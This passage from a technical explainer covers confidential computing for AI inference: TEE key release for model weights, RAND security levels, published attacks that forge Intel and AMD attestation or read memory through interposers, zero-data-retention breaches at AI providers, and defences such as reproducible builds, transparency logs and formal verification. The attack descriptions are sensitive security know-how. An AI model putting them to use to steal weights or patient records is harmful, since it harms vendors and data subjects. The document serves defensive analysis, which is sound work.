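| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states |

SL5 is a weaker claim than the others: RAND says only that such a system "could plausibly be claimed" to withstand these operations.

RAND calls for confidential computing from SL4 upwards. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list three conditions for it. The TEE must resist physical attacks, the key that encrypts the weights must be created inside the TEE and stay there, and the code in the TEE must be specified in advance, audited and signed. The second condition effectively requires the key service to run inside the TEE. SL5 adds an "irrecoverable key policy", which rules out any backup route to the key, so losing the key means losing that copy of the weights.

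NVIDIA's sequence does not meet the second condition, because the server fetches the key from outside. The first condition is hard for AMD's chips to meet, because their design does not cover physical attacks. This architecture protects a vendor better than shipping readable weights does, but using it is not enough to claim SL4.

RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and that confidential computing on AI hardware was not ready for production. Its judgement about confidential computing is out of date, because NVIDIA now describes its architecture as validated for production use in regulated industries. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed widely about what SL4 and SL5 should require. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. But they agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing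 was the right next step.

Controlling key release protects only the encrypted copy of the model. Training usually takes place outside a TEE, so the weights exist in readable form before the vendor encrypts them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest either destroying the readable weights once the encrypted copy is ready or training inside a TEE as well. If the vendor does neither, a thief could steal the readable weights without needing the key.

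### Approvals that go out of date

Suppose the vendor discovers a flaw in version 1 of its serving software that lets a specially written request take over the program. The vendor releases version 2 and adds its measurement to the reference values, but nobody removes the measurement for version 1. An attacker who controls the host can start version 1 and pass attestation, because the chip is genuine and the measurement is still among the reference values. Once the key service releases the key, the attacker can exploit the flaw inside the TEE and take the weights.

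Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack. The remedy is to revoke approval of the old version as soon as a safe replacement is running, or immediately if the flaw is serious enough to justify an interruption. The vendor can also encrypt new weights under a key the old version was never allowed to obtain.

Operators keep old approvals because an update may fail and force them to go back to the previous version. NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* tells operators to preserve rollback values when they update the software in the VM. That is sensible after an ordinary update, but after a security fix the same values would let an attacker return to the vulnerable version. Operators can keep the values on record for a later investigation, as long as the key service no longer accepts them.

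Similarly, a release policy can refuse old firmware only if the attestation report gives the correct firmware version. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that lets an attacker forge that version on AMD's Milan processors, which NVIDIA's version 1.0.0 supports.

Outdated reference values can also block a sound machine. NVIDIA repairs some of its Hopper GPUs by permanently switching off a faulty memory channel. This changes the GPU's measurements, so drivers before version r550.127.05 reject the repaired chip even though its security is unaffected. Someone under pressure to restore the hospital's service might be tempted to loosen the checks.

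NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling* allows an operator to restart or replace the VM in an emergency, but this "break-glass" access does not include readable keys. If the repair changes a measured component, the key service releases no production keys until someone reviews and approves the new measurement.

Releasing the key only to a verified machine can make the model unavailable. According to NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests*, the system should withhold the key when certificates expire, the GPU is in the wrong mode or the key service is down. If the hospital's server restarts during one of these failures, it can't load the model. The appendix also recommends testing refusals as well as successes. An approved VM should receive a harmless test key, and a VM with an altered disk image or even a different number of processors should receive no key.

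### Keys already released

Removing an approval or disabling a key stops future releases. In NVIDIA's tests, a server whose key the vendor has disabled fails to decrypt the model at startup. A server that is already running has the weights in memory and can continue without requesting the key again.

One remedy is to repeat the attestation. In *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs*, a key service releases each VM's disk key at start-up, and the VM must then attest again about every 72 minutes. If the vendor withdraws an approval just after one check, the machine may run for more than an hour before the next. The repeated check can detect a withdrawn approval or a revoked certificate, but not an attacker who has taken over the running software.

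A failed check also doesn't erase the key. Either the software inside the TEE must delete it, or the operator must shut the machine down, and the operator may be the attacker. An authorisation that expires is safer. The software must obtain a new one at fixed intervals and stop if none arrives, so an attacker gains nothing by blocking the vendor's messages. This still relies on the approved software to stop, and on a clock that the host can't set back.

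No remedy works once an attacker has both the data key and a copy of the encrypted weights. Changing the key protects only later copies. An attacker with only the encrypted file can keep it and wait for a key to leak or for the encryption to become breakable, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic call "harvest now, decrypt later".

### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released an open format that addresses several of these problems. According to *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026), the format is for models that run on a customer's own infrastructure, where the builder has a contract but no technical means to enforce it. In the hospital example, the operator would be the hospital itself, and the vendor would want protection from the hospital.

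The Weight Custody Manifest is a file that identifies a particular set of weights and states the conditions for decrypting them, including the approved measurements of the serving software and the required hardware evidence. The model's builder and the custodian, who runs the key service, both sign it. The key broker stores the identity of the approved manifest in advance, so an attacker can't substitute one they signed themselves. This makes it harder to change the policy unnoticed than in the stolen-account case, although someone who takes over the broker could still change which manifest it accepts.

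The release then works much as in NVIDIA's sequence, with a single-use challenge and a key that only the attested workload can decrypt. Authorisation also expires. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, written by OPAQUE's Imran Siddique, explains that the server must renew it on schedule or stop serving and wipe the key.

Siddique ran the public example with two requests. The broker released the key for the request with the approved measurement. It refused the other request because its changed measurement was not on the accepted list. Both requests used synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. The example loaded no weights and ran in ordinary software without a TEE, so it tested only the broker's decision.

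The format's test suite has the same limits. All 91 cases passed, but they use made-up root certificates and omit the cryptographic check of GPU evidence. They are also OPAQUE's tests of its own software, which Siddique says are not an independent certification. Key wiping is also unproven, since a program can record that it has deleted a key while a copy remains in memory. OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on real hardware, including an NVIDIA H100 and separate AMD and Intel servers, but a vendor would still have to test the machine it plans to use.

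Siddique also warns that an approved program with a function for exporting the weights still has that function inside the TEE. Pogorelec notes that a broker cannot distinguish a genuine chip's signature from one made with a signing key extracted from the hardware. An attacker with such a key could forge a report containing every approved measurement, and the broker would send the model's decryption key to an unprotected machine.

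## Attacks that forge the hardware's proof

A forged attestation report passes every check described so far, so the hospital would send its records to an unprotected machine. Since September 2025, researchers have published several ways to forge reports for Intel and AMD chips. Some require attaching cheap equipment to the server's memory, and others need only software.

### Why one stolen key is enough

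A verifier usually accepts a report from any chip whose signing key Intel or AMD has certified, without checking which server the chip belongs to. An attacker who extracts the signing key from one chip can therefore write a report with any launch digest and sign it on an ordinary laptop.

The defences against replay and relay attacks don't stop a forged report. The attacker puts the verifier's fresh nonce and a hash of their own TLS public key into it, so the report matches the connection, which ends at the attacker's machine.

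The chip can come from outside the operator's data centre. Suppose a thief has copied the vendor's encrypted weights from the operator's disks. The thief buys a second-hand server, extracts its signing key and uses it to get the decryption key from the broker. The vendor loses the model even if the operator is honest and its servers are intact. The same signing key works against every other company whose verifier accepts that chip.

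Researchers used a forged report to join the test version of Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps its data confidential with a secret shared among its servers. The network then sent them that secret, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by a developer at the blockchain company Ritual.

### Reading memory from outside the chip

Three attacks from autumn 2025 use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. They work because memory encryption on these servers is still deterministic, so encrypting the same data again gives the same result.

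WireTap and TEE.fail only observe, recovering a secret key while the processor is using it by matching encrypted values to their likely contents. Battering RAM interferes with memory addresses so that two of them lead to the same location, which gives the attacker a second way into protected memory. The cost of Battering RAM in the table comes from KU Leuven, where part of the team works, and the other costs and times come from the Ritual essay.

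| Attack | Affected hardware | Equipment | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX, DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | An attestation signing key, in under 45 minutes |
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, DDR4 memory | Under €50 | On Intel, the ability to read and write protected memory |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | An Intel attestation key, in about 15 minutes; other signing keys from inside an AMD VM |

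TEE.fail is the most serious of the three for the hospital, because it works on current servers and on TDX, one of the VM-level TEEs that NVIDIA's protected GPUs require. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the company's fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6 as affected. The attacker needs physical access and control of the operating system, both of which an operator has. An earlier study had put the cost of equipment for such an attack at around $170,000, but Chuang, Seto and colleagues' *TEE.fail* describes a setup built from second-hand parts with tweezers and simple soldering irons.

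The researchers took the key that Intel certifies for each machine, which is used to authenticate the keys that sign SGX and TDX reports. The machine had Intel's best rating, "UpToDate", so the attack did not depend on a missing update. According to the Ritual essay, the researchers then forged a TDX report with nonsensical measurements, and it passed verification with the same rating.

They also defeated NVIDIA's attestation without breaking the GPU. They presented a genuine report from another computer's GPU as their own, and ran a notebook server and a front end for a language model outside any TEE. When the CPU report is forged, there may be no measured software to collect the report from the attached GPU.

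On AMD's Zen 5 processors, the researchers extracted signing keys that a standard encryption library was using inside a protected VM. AMD's newest chips hide encrypted memory from the hypervisor, but an interposer reads it directly from the memory connection. If the stolen key is the server's TLS key, the attacker can impersonate the server using a genuine AMD report instead of forging one.

Intel has indicated that it cannot change the memory encryption through a microcode update, the usual way to fix a processor already in use, so the affected chips will remain vulnerable for as long as they last.

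### Breaking AMD's protection with software

Fabricked, an attack from ETH Zurich, needs only control of the hypervisor and the motherboard's start-up firmware, whereas an interposer requires someone to open the server. AMD's design treats both the hypervisor and that firmware as hostile.

The AMD Secure Processor writes the first version of SEV-SNP's page-ownership table when protection starts. In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde found that malicious firmware could change how the chip routes memory traffic, so that these writes never arrived. The Secure Processor still reported a successful start, and the attacker kept control of the table. The researchers could then read and alter a VM's memory, forge its attestation report, and switch on debugging after the customer had checked that it was off.

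In Fabricked, the Secure Processor signs the false report itself and the attacker doesn't extract a key, so the forgery works only on the machine under attack. In tests on a Zen 5 processor, the attack succeeded every time. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that AMD published its advisory in April 2026, with firmware updates for Zen 3, 4 and 5.

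*BREAKFAST*, by Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde of the same laboratory, describes a second attack of this kind. It makes the Secure Processor change settings that the hypervisor has no permission to change, which switches off the checks that keep attached devices out of a VM's memory. The attack forges attestation on Zen 4 and Zen 5 in 1 to 25 milliseconds. AMD has fixed the flaws, and a verifier can require the repaired Zen 5 firmware by the version number listed in AMD (2026).

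That demand is useful only if an unrepaired chip can't claim the new version. AMD's signing keys are meant to prevent this. For each layer of firmware, the chip derives a chain of secrets from a root seed fused into it:

secret for version 255 = root seed

secret for version v − 1 = hash(secret for version v)

Firmware at version 3 receives the third secret. It can compute the second by hashing, but it can't compute the fourth, because the hash can't be reversed. An attacker who takes over old firmware can therefore sign only as that version or an earlier one. Anyone who has the root seed can sign as any version, including versions AMD has not released.

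*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* describes how Shen and Qin extracted the root seed from Milan, the first generation of AMD processors with SEV-SNP. They first ran their own code on the Secure Processor through a flaw that AMD had acknowledged in 2021. AMD responded at the time by raising the version number, which confined an attacker to the oldest secrets. The researchers then found that the chip blocks firmware from reading the fuses that hold the seed but lets it write to them, and write access was enough to work out the seed. The attack needs no physical access, but the attacker must control the host and be able to replace its firmware, which the server's remote management controller allows.

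AMD replied in April 2026 that it saw no need for action, because the attack depends on the flaw it had already disclosed. This answer is weak because the earlier remedy relied on attackers being unable to forge version numbers, and with the root seed they can. AMD can't repair the original flaw either, since it is in start-up code permanently built into the chip. The paper mostly proposes changes to the hardware or to how it derives keys. A vendor that wants to rely on attestation should therefore refuse Milan processors for now, whatever firmware version they report.

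A host can also defeat attestation without forging anything. The Ritual essay describes BadAML, an attack in which a malicious host hides code in the hardware description tables that it passes to the VM at start-up. The VM's kernel runs this code with access to private memory. If the launch measurements leave these tables out, the attestation report is genuine and matches the reference values even though the VM has run the attacker's code. Intel's TDX can measure the tables if the operator configures it to.

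### When the customer attacks the operator

The operator also has reason to worry, because it runs GPU programs written by strangers. In April 2026, University of Toronto researchers announced GPUBreach, an attack that starts from a GPU program with no special privileges.

The attack uses Rowhammer, a weakness in memory chips that means repeatedly reading the same rows of memory cells can change bits in neighbouring rows. In The Hacker News (2026), co-author Gururaj Saileshwar explains that these changes corrupt the tables that control which GPU memory each program may use. The attacker's program can then read and write all of the GPU's memory, and it uses this access to exploit bugs in NVIDIA's driver and gain full administrator rights on the computer.

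Servers have a unit called the IOMMU that restricts which parts of main memory a device can reach. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) reports that turning it on stops two related attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, but not GPUBreach.

The researchers reported the attack to NVIDIA in November 2025 and later to Google, Amazon and Microsoft. CyberInsider reports that NVIDIA said it might update its existing Rowhammer advisory. Fixing the driver would block the last step of the attack, but the bit flips come from the memory chips.

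GPUBreach doesn't forge attestation, and its relevance to the hospital's server is uncertain. The demonstration used an RTX A6000, a workstation card with a different type of memory from the H100 and B200. In the confidential design, NVIDIA's driver runs inside the customer's VM, so a driver bug would first endanger that VM. On a server where several customers share one driver, a malicious customer could use such a bug to take over the host and attack the others.

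### Whether physical attacks count

Intel and AMD treat the software attacks as flaws to repair, at least in principle, but they don't accept that the interposer attacks are flaws. Intel (2025) notes its 2021 statement that this kind of memory encryption gives only limited confidentiality against someone with physical access, and no protection against tampering or replay. It didn't plan to issue a vulnerability record. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) rules out mitigations because SEV-SNP isn't designed to protect against physical attacks.

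The companies are consistent, and the exclusion is reasonable for many customers. A business that trusts its cloud provider but worries about a hacked hypervisor loses little, because it can assume that the provider keeps strangers away from the servers.

The hospital and the vendor can't rely on the operator to keep the server physically secure, because the operator is one of the parties they distrust. Chuang and colleagues note that chip makers rely on the operator for physical security, even though many customers use TEEs precisely so that they don't have to trust the operator. NVIDIA markets its architecture as a solution for three parties that distrust one another, but on these CPUs it can't protect the hospital and the vendor from an operator who is willing to open the server.

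In remarks quoted in the Ritual essay, Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google, instead calls it a mistake to try to remove the host from the list of trusted parties. On this view, the technology is valuable because it makes forced disclosure of customer data too expensive. That benefit is real but much smaller than a guarantee that the operator can't read the records.

The boundary of AMD's threat model is also less firm than its advisories suggest, because AMD will sometimes fix a physical weakness if firmware can do it. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes an attack that requires physical access and falls outside the threat model, but lists firmware updates against it from December 2025.

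### Knowing which chip it is and where

A verifier that accepts any certified chip can be fooled with a key stolen from any such chip, wherever it is. To reduce this risk, the vendor's verifier could accept only a list of individual processors that someone has confirmed are in a secure building. It would then reject the key from the thief's second-hand server, because that server's chip is not on the list. This works only with reports that identify the chip, so the vendor would have to reject reports signed with the shared key that AMD offers to cloud providers.

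The vendor also has to trust whoever compiles the list. Proof of Cloud, a project that several blockchain companies support, sends human witnesses to confirm who controls each processor. The Ritual essay notes that checking processors one at a time doesn't scale, and that the project had planned continuous monitoring but not yet started it. Someone could also extract a key before the witness arrives or after the witness leaves.

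Alternatively, the operator can sign a statement that the machine is its own, as Microsoft's Azure does. According to the essay, Google's ordinary confidential VMs did not have this, so anyone could run Google's published firmware at home and get a TDX report that appeared to come from a Google data centre. Intel has published a standard way for any operator to sign the identity of each processor it holds. Resetting a processor gives it a new identity and cancels earlier statements, so a key stolen before the reset can't be used to fool anyone who checks the operator's statements. When the essay appeared, Intel had not released the tools, and AMD had announced no equivalent.

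An operator's signed statement that a server is in its building protects the vendor against thieves elsewhere, but not against the operator itself, which could put an interposer in the server and still sign truthfully.

Guards and locks have the same problem, although they make an attack harder. Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control, so an outsider would struggle to reach a server, and a dishonest employee might need accomplices. The hospital could add protection by choosing a service in which one company runs the software and another guards the building. TEE.fail requires physical access and control of the operating system, so the two companies would have to cooperate, or one would have to break into the other's part. A government that can give secret orders to both companies would still be able to carry out the attack.

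### Withdrawing trust from broken chips

If a chip maker learns that an attacker has extracted a chip's key, it can revoke the key's certificate, and verifiers that check for revocation will then reject the chip. Revocation restores trust quickly once the theft is known, and it adds no new trusted party. But a forged report carries a valid signature, so a verifier can't detect the forgery from the report itself. Chuang and colleagues extracted their key from a machine that Intel still rated as fully up to date.

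Chip makers have also been slow to withdraw trust from whole groups of vulnerable machines. According to Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, some Intel SGX platforms kept their trusted status in 2022 for months after researchers had disclosed the flaws. Revoking a popular processor would cut off every honest customer who uses it. The vendor can be stricter than Intel or AMD by setting its own rules for the key broker, but it would then have fewer servers to choose from.

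### Requiring two manufacturers

An attacker who can forge proofs from Intel's chips may not be able to forge them from AMD's. The hospital could send the same request to an Intel server and an AMD server run by different operators and compare the answers. If the model is run so that its results are repeatable, a mismatch would reveal a tampered answer unless the attacker controlled both servers.

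The same arrangement weakens secrecy. Both servers hold the patient's record and the weights, so an attacker can steal both by breaking into either server. The Ritual essay argues more generally that adding operators strengthens integrity but weakens confidentiality. Cryptographers can split a secret so that no single machine ever holds all of it, but computing on the pieces takes extra time and network traffic. Methods that check an answer by replaying or proving the computation also don't hide the record from the machine that computes on it.

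A server with an Intel CPU and an NVIDIA GPU already provides signatures from two manufacturers, but TEE.fail defeated that combination by breaking only the CPU's. The GPU's signature is independent evidence only if something other than the CPU's signature ties the GPU report to that machine.

### Better memory encryption

The remaining defense is to fix the memory encryption itself. Intel's older SGX chips for personal computers used non-deterministic encryption and detected tampering and replay. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel dropped these protections on servers to raise protected memory from 512 megabytes to one terabyte. They call for more research into encryption that provides the stronger protections at server scale.

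Intel says an integrity mode available on its fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors gives additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM, which change where memory addresses lead. The integrity check does not detect TEE.fail, because that attack reads memory without changing it.

Memory encryption that never produced the same ciphertext twice for the same data would defeat the dictionaries behind WireTap and TEE.fail, even if the operator owned the building and employed the guards. It would add no trusted party beyond the chip maker, whom the hospital has to trust anyway. But it requires new processors and would not stop every physical attack. Shen and Qin cite 2021 work in which Buhren and colleagues extracted root secrets from AMD chips up to Zen 3 by disturbing the voltage supply, without reading the memory.

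## Checking application code that may be malicious or faulty

Suppose the chip in the hospital's server is sound, nobody has tampered with the machine, and the attestation report is genuine. The hospital then knows which program is running, but not whether it is harmless.

The program might summarise every patient record correctly and also write a copy to a log on the host, a case Kang (2026) warns of in *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference*. As with LiteLLM's October release, the server would still pass attestation if the vendor had approved this version. Encrypted memory doesn't help, because the approved code sends the records out of the TEE.

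Non-malicious code can have the same effect if it has a bug. In November 2026 an attacker broke into a server of NEAR AI, a company that sells AI inference inside TEEs. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) traces the break-in to a flaw in SGLang, the open-source program that ran its models. The attacker could run code inside the protected server, and on November 8 could have read the requests the server was processing, including those in confidential mode.

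Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, explains how the attack worked. SGLang has a control route for updating a model's weights, and data sent to this route can be executed as code. The route should require an administrator password, but NEAR AI's configuration never set one. A second bug, in NEAR AI's own proxy, let outside requests reach the route.

### Providers that promised to keep nothing

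Many providers promise "zero data retention" (ZDR), meaning that they don't routinely store prompts and answers after processing a request. Between July and November 2026, HD Moore's team at the security company Dragos tested such promises by sending about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained canaries, such as a unique web address and fake keys to an empty Amazon cloud account. If anyone opened the address or tried the keys, the researchers could tell which prompt had leaked.

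*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports breaches at three providers and ignored zero data retention (ZDR) settings. None of the three knew about the intruders until Dragos told them, and *Dragos* (Cornelißen, 2026) dates the earliest break-in to mid-July. The news site anoni.net reports in *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026) that the attackers at one provider took every request the researchers sent during several short periods, and that someone tried some of the keys within hours. At the other two, the stolen prompts included some that the researchers had marked ZDR.

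Other leaks involved no break-in. Some requests went through a resale marketplace, where the cheapest seller gets the job and can log the customer's prompts. The sellers that the researchers traced tried to log in to test servers mentioned in the prompts, and appeared to be individuals on home internet connections. A Chinese AI laboratory extracted web addresses from more than half of the prompts sent to its models, and from about two-thirds of the prompts marked "zero data retention" (ZDR) or "no data collection".

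The Chinese developer MiniMax later explained that its security monitoring had copied web addresses from some forwarded requests into a log and automatically opened some of them. It has switched this off on the routes it identified and deleted the addresses. A provider can therefore break its promise through a security tool, even if it never planned to keep customers' data.

OpenRouter, a company that forwards requests to many providers, responded by removing three of them. It also withdrew ZDR status from 125 endpoints, the entry points through which providers offer particular models. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) says that some of these withdrawals were precautionary and that the findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself.

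The hospital could test its provider with made-up patient records that contain canaries, which are fake keys that trigger an alert when someone tries them. If the provider stores a record but nobody tries the keys, the test won't detect it. The hospital therefore needs evidence about the code before it sends real records.

### From source code to measurement

A measurement becomes useful evidence about a program's behaviour through a chain of steps:

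1. The developer makes the source code available.
2. Auditors read it and look for ways in which it could leak or keep data.
3. Several parties build the program from that source and confirm that they get identical files.
4. The developer publishes the measurement of the resulting image.
5. The hospital's verifier accepts only a server whose attestation report contains that measurement.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic want all parties to be able to audit the source code. If only the vendor and operator can see it, the hospital has to trust what they say about it, so open source serves the hospital better. Publishing the code should do the vendor little harm, because the program only has to load and run a model, and the secret weights arrive separately in encrypted form.

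The third step is necessary because the compiled program may not match the source that the auditors read. An attacker who controls the build machine can insert code during compilation. Even without an attacker, no single party should control the build. If the vendor builds the program, the hospital can't rule out an added function that copies patient records, and if the operator builds it, the vendor can't rule out one that copies the weights.

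Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe three routes to "binary assurance", meaning evidence that the compiled program matches its source.

The first is a reproducible build, in which one party publishes the compiled program and the others build it themselves and compare the results. If the files are identical bit for bit, it doesn't matter who made the published copy. This takes care, because a build can record the time or a folder name, which changes the hash. Compiling the code, assembling the container image and packaging it for the TEE must all be reproducible.

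Without a reproducible build, analysts can use tools such as BinDiff to check the compiled program against the source. This requires more judgement than comparing two hashes, because a compiler rearranges code and a small malicious change may be hard to recognise.

The third route is to use a program that an independent organisation or open-source project has already built. The hospital then depends on that organisation's or project's evidence, which should come from a reproducible build or binary analysis. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that users must check whether such assurances are legitimate.

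All three routes can fail if the tools are compromised. If every party downloads the same malicious compiler, they can all build the same malicious program with matching hashes. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 talk that showed developers downloading tools for Intel's SGX over an unencrypted connection, where an attacker on the network could have replaced them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also advise starting from an empty container image and adding only the libraries the program needs, because each library adds code to audit.

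### When the vendor won't publish its code

A vendor may refuse to publish its serving software for commercial reasons. For this case Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, proposes two further programs, both running inside TEEs and both open to inspection. The first builds the vendor's secret source code, and the second audits it. Each produces a signed certificate:

build certificate: source hash + build settings hash → program measurement

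audit certificate: source hash + build settings hash → audit results

The hospital's verifier checks that both certificates contain the same source and settings hashes, and that the measurement in the build certificate matches the one in the server's attestation report. It can then connect the running program to the audit results without seeing the code.

The vendor could still run many audits and show the hospital only the favourable ones. Imamura therefore recommends that the customer specify which audits it requires. How much a result proves also depends on the audit method. Fuzzing, for example, feeds a program large numbers of unusual inputs, and a pass shows only that no failure appeared during that test.

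Imamura's prototype ran Bandit, a tool that looks for security problems in Python code, inside an Intel SGX enclave, and showed that the certificates can work on a small scale. The design depends on attestation of the builder, the auditor and the server, so an attacker who can forge attestation reports can also forge the certificates.

### Auditors who saw the open door

Outsiders were reading NEAR AI's public code and configuration. Miller describes the work of one, teemoon, a company that makes an Android app for NEAR AI's service and has reviewed every NEAR AI image since July 2026. In August, teemoon noted that SGLang's control routes required no password. In September, it noted that only NEAR AI's proxy stood between those routes and outside requests. Teemoon later wrote that its audits had "recorded the open door", but they missed the two flaws that completed the attack in November.

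Miller found little professional auditing of this kind of software. The exception was zkSecurity's 2025 audit of dstack, which underlies the services of both NEAR AI and its competitor Phala. Miller knew of no private inference provider with a bug bounty that covered these systems. The hospital should therefore ask who has audited the code, since publishing it only makes an audit possible.

### A public log of every release

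Suppose a government orders the vendor to make a special version that copies the records of one hospital. The vendor signs it as usual and gives that hospital a new reference value. The other customers still get the normal version, so their auditors find nothing wrong.

A transparency log makes this harder to hide. It is a public list of releases that the developer can add to, but nobody can remove an entry without detection. The hospital's software rejects any server whose measurement is not in the log, so the special version can't reach the hospital unless it appears on the public list, where researchers can ask what it is for.

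The log has to be the same for everyone. If its operator could show one list to the hospital and another to researchers, a special version sent only to the hospital would stay hidden from the researchers, so readers need to compare hashes of the lists they receive. Logging a release makes it visible but doesn't check whether it is malicious or faulty, so someone still has to examine the software.

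### How Apple and Google do it

Apple's Private Cloud Compute runs AI requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, a server deletes the user's data once it has returned the answer. Apple enforces this partly by leaving out ordinary administrative tools. The servers have no remote shell for staff to type commands into and no general-purpose logging. Only predefined, reviewed logs and metrics can leave the servers. Each restart also replaces the encryption keys for the data volume, so anything stored there earlier becomes unreadable.

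Apple records the measurements of all the code on these servers in a transparency log. A user's device encrypts its request only for servers whose attested measurements match a logged release. An outside company's relay hides the user's internet address, and the system that distributes requests doesn't receive the sender's identity. An attacker who took over one server would therefore find it hard to direct a chosen person's requests to it.

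Apple promises to publish every production image within 90 days of its entry in the log, or sooner if the relevant software update comes out first. Devices could therefore use a release for weeks before outsiders can inspect it, although its measurement is already public. Apple also publishes only part of the source code and builds the software itself, so outside researchers rely mostly on binary analysis. Apple provides a simulated server that runs on a Mac for this purpose.

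Google's Private AI Compute is a similar system for mobile devices. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that attestation takes place before a Pixel phone connects to Google's AMD servers. But for the first release, Google relied on an external auditor's approval of the design and planned to add "deeper independent verifiability" later.

The security firm NCC Group spent 21 person-days auditing the architecture and then examined selected components (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025). These included the software library that sets up encrypted sessions and the relay that hides users' internet addresses, according to InfoQ (2025). The Hacker News (2025) reports that NCC Group found a timing leak in the relay that could identify users under certain conditions. Google rated the risk as low because traffic from many users makes the timing hard to interpret.

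A paid review like Google's can find subtle faults that volunteers might miss, but it covers only the version the reviewers saw. Apple's log covers each new release, because devices check it before they send data. Ideally, the hospital would have both, and the audit report would identify the reviewed version by its logged measurement.

In 2026 Apple extended its service to Google's data centres, using Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* treats everything from the firmware to the application as part of the trusted computing base, including the host software that confidential computing normally excludes. Apple and Google built that host software together, and Google Cloud describes it as open source. For components that could leak user data if compromised, attestation must rely on at least two independent manufacturers. Apple planned to phase in all the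 protections during a summer preview.

### Proving what a program cannot do

An audit can miss a bug, and a test covers only the inputs that someone tried. Formal verification uses a mathematical proof to show that a program has a stated property in every execution the proof covers, including those with hostile inputs. An attack that breaks the property would therefore have to exploit something the proof doesn't cover.

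"The server keeps no prompts" is too vague to prove and has to become several precise statements. One is that the program can't write a prompt to any file. Another is that it can send output only to the person who made the request. A third concerns memory that the server uses again for the next patient:

answer(request, model, old memory A) = answer(request, model, old memory B)

If this holds for any A and B, nothing left over from earlier patients can affect the answer. Ordinary memory checks can't guarantee this. As a model writes, it stores intermediate results in a key-value cache to avoid repeating calculations for each new token. In Kang's example, a server answering Bob reads cache entries left by Alice's medical record. Every memory access could be valid, yet Bob's answer might reveal something about Alice.

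In December 2026 Kang presented Confine, a project that takes two approaches to proving such properties.

| | Verity | Bastion |
|---|---|---|
| Software | A service designed for verification | llama2.c, an existing program, unmodified |
| Model | Qwen3-0.6B | Any weights in the supported Llama-2-7B layout |
| What Kang proved | The model's computation is correct; a successful answer depends only on the current request and the approved model, and returns through the requester's encrypted channel | The program can't create, change or delete files, and can write output only to one private pipe |

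Verity also verifies controls on how the service creates worker processes and reuses private memory. Bastion guarantees less about the answer, but it shows that a proof is possible for a program not written to be verified. Its proof covers any weights in the right layout, so it holds even if someone has poisoned the model.

Both approaches still need attestation to show that the server is running the program that the proof covers.

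Each proof also relies on assumptions. A proof about source code assumes that the compiler translates it correctly. Bastion avoids this assumption for its stated property because its proof is about the compiled program. A proof about the main program has to cover the libraries the program calls or assume that they behave as described. The proof also needs an accurate description of the processor and operating system. An attacker who can read the server's memory with an interposer can copy the records even if the program follows every rule in the proof.

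The stated property may also not cover everything the hospital is worried about. Bastion's output goes into a private pipe, so whatever program reads from the pipe could still log the answer. The property doesn't cover information leaked through the timing of the output either.

The main limitation is scale, since Verity's model has 0.6 billion weights and Bastion's has seven billion, far fewer than the largest models. Neither proof covers SGLang, the program behind the NEAR AI incident. A proof for a large GPU server would also have to cover NVIDIA's largely closed CUDA software or assume that it works correctly. For now, the hospital could ask for proofs of the small components that handle readable records and rely on audits for the rest.

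### Settings outside the measured image

Even proven code can behave badly with the wrong settings. Meta's WhatsApp service uses TEEs to summarise private messages. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes how the service loaded a configuration file after the hardware had taken its measurement. A malicious insider could have added a line to the file that made the system load extra code at startup, for instance to record every message, and the attestation would still have passed.

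Meta now restricts which characters these settings may contain and rejects settings known to be dangerous. The flaw was one of 28 issues found in the audit, eight of which were high-severity. Before launch, Meta fixed 16 issues completely and four partly, and left eight minor ones unfixed. Trail of Bits concludes that a TEE must treat anything it loads but does not measure as hostile.

The simplest way to measure a setting is to build it into the image, but then someone has to approve a new measurement after every change. Imamura describes an alternative already in use for containers. When the VM starts, the host puts a hash of the settings file into a special field of the attestation report. Software inside the VM hashes the file it receives and continues only if the two hashes match. A dishonest host could supply a different file with a matching hash, but the hospital's verifier would detect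 the unapproved hash in the report.

When settings can change after startup, the server has to keep adding to its record of them while it runs. Linux can hash files when programs open them and extend a register with each hash, as in measured boot. The verifier can then reject a server that has loaded an unapproved settings file or a library with a known flaw. Apple's servers also run services whose configuration can change at runtime. Apple's security guide has an appendix on them, according to the contents list reproduced by ConductAtlas.

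For the hospital, four kinds of settings matter most:

| Setting | What a harmful change could do | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
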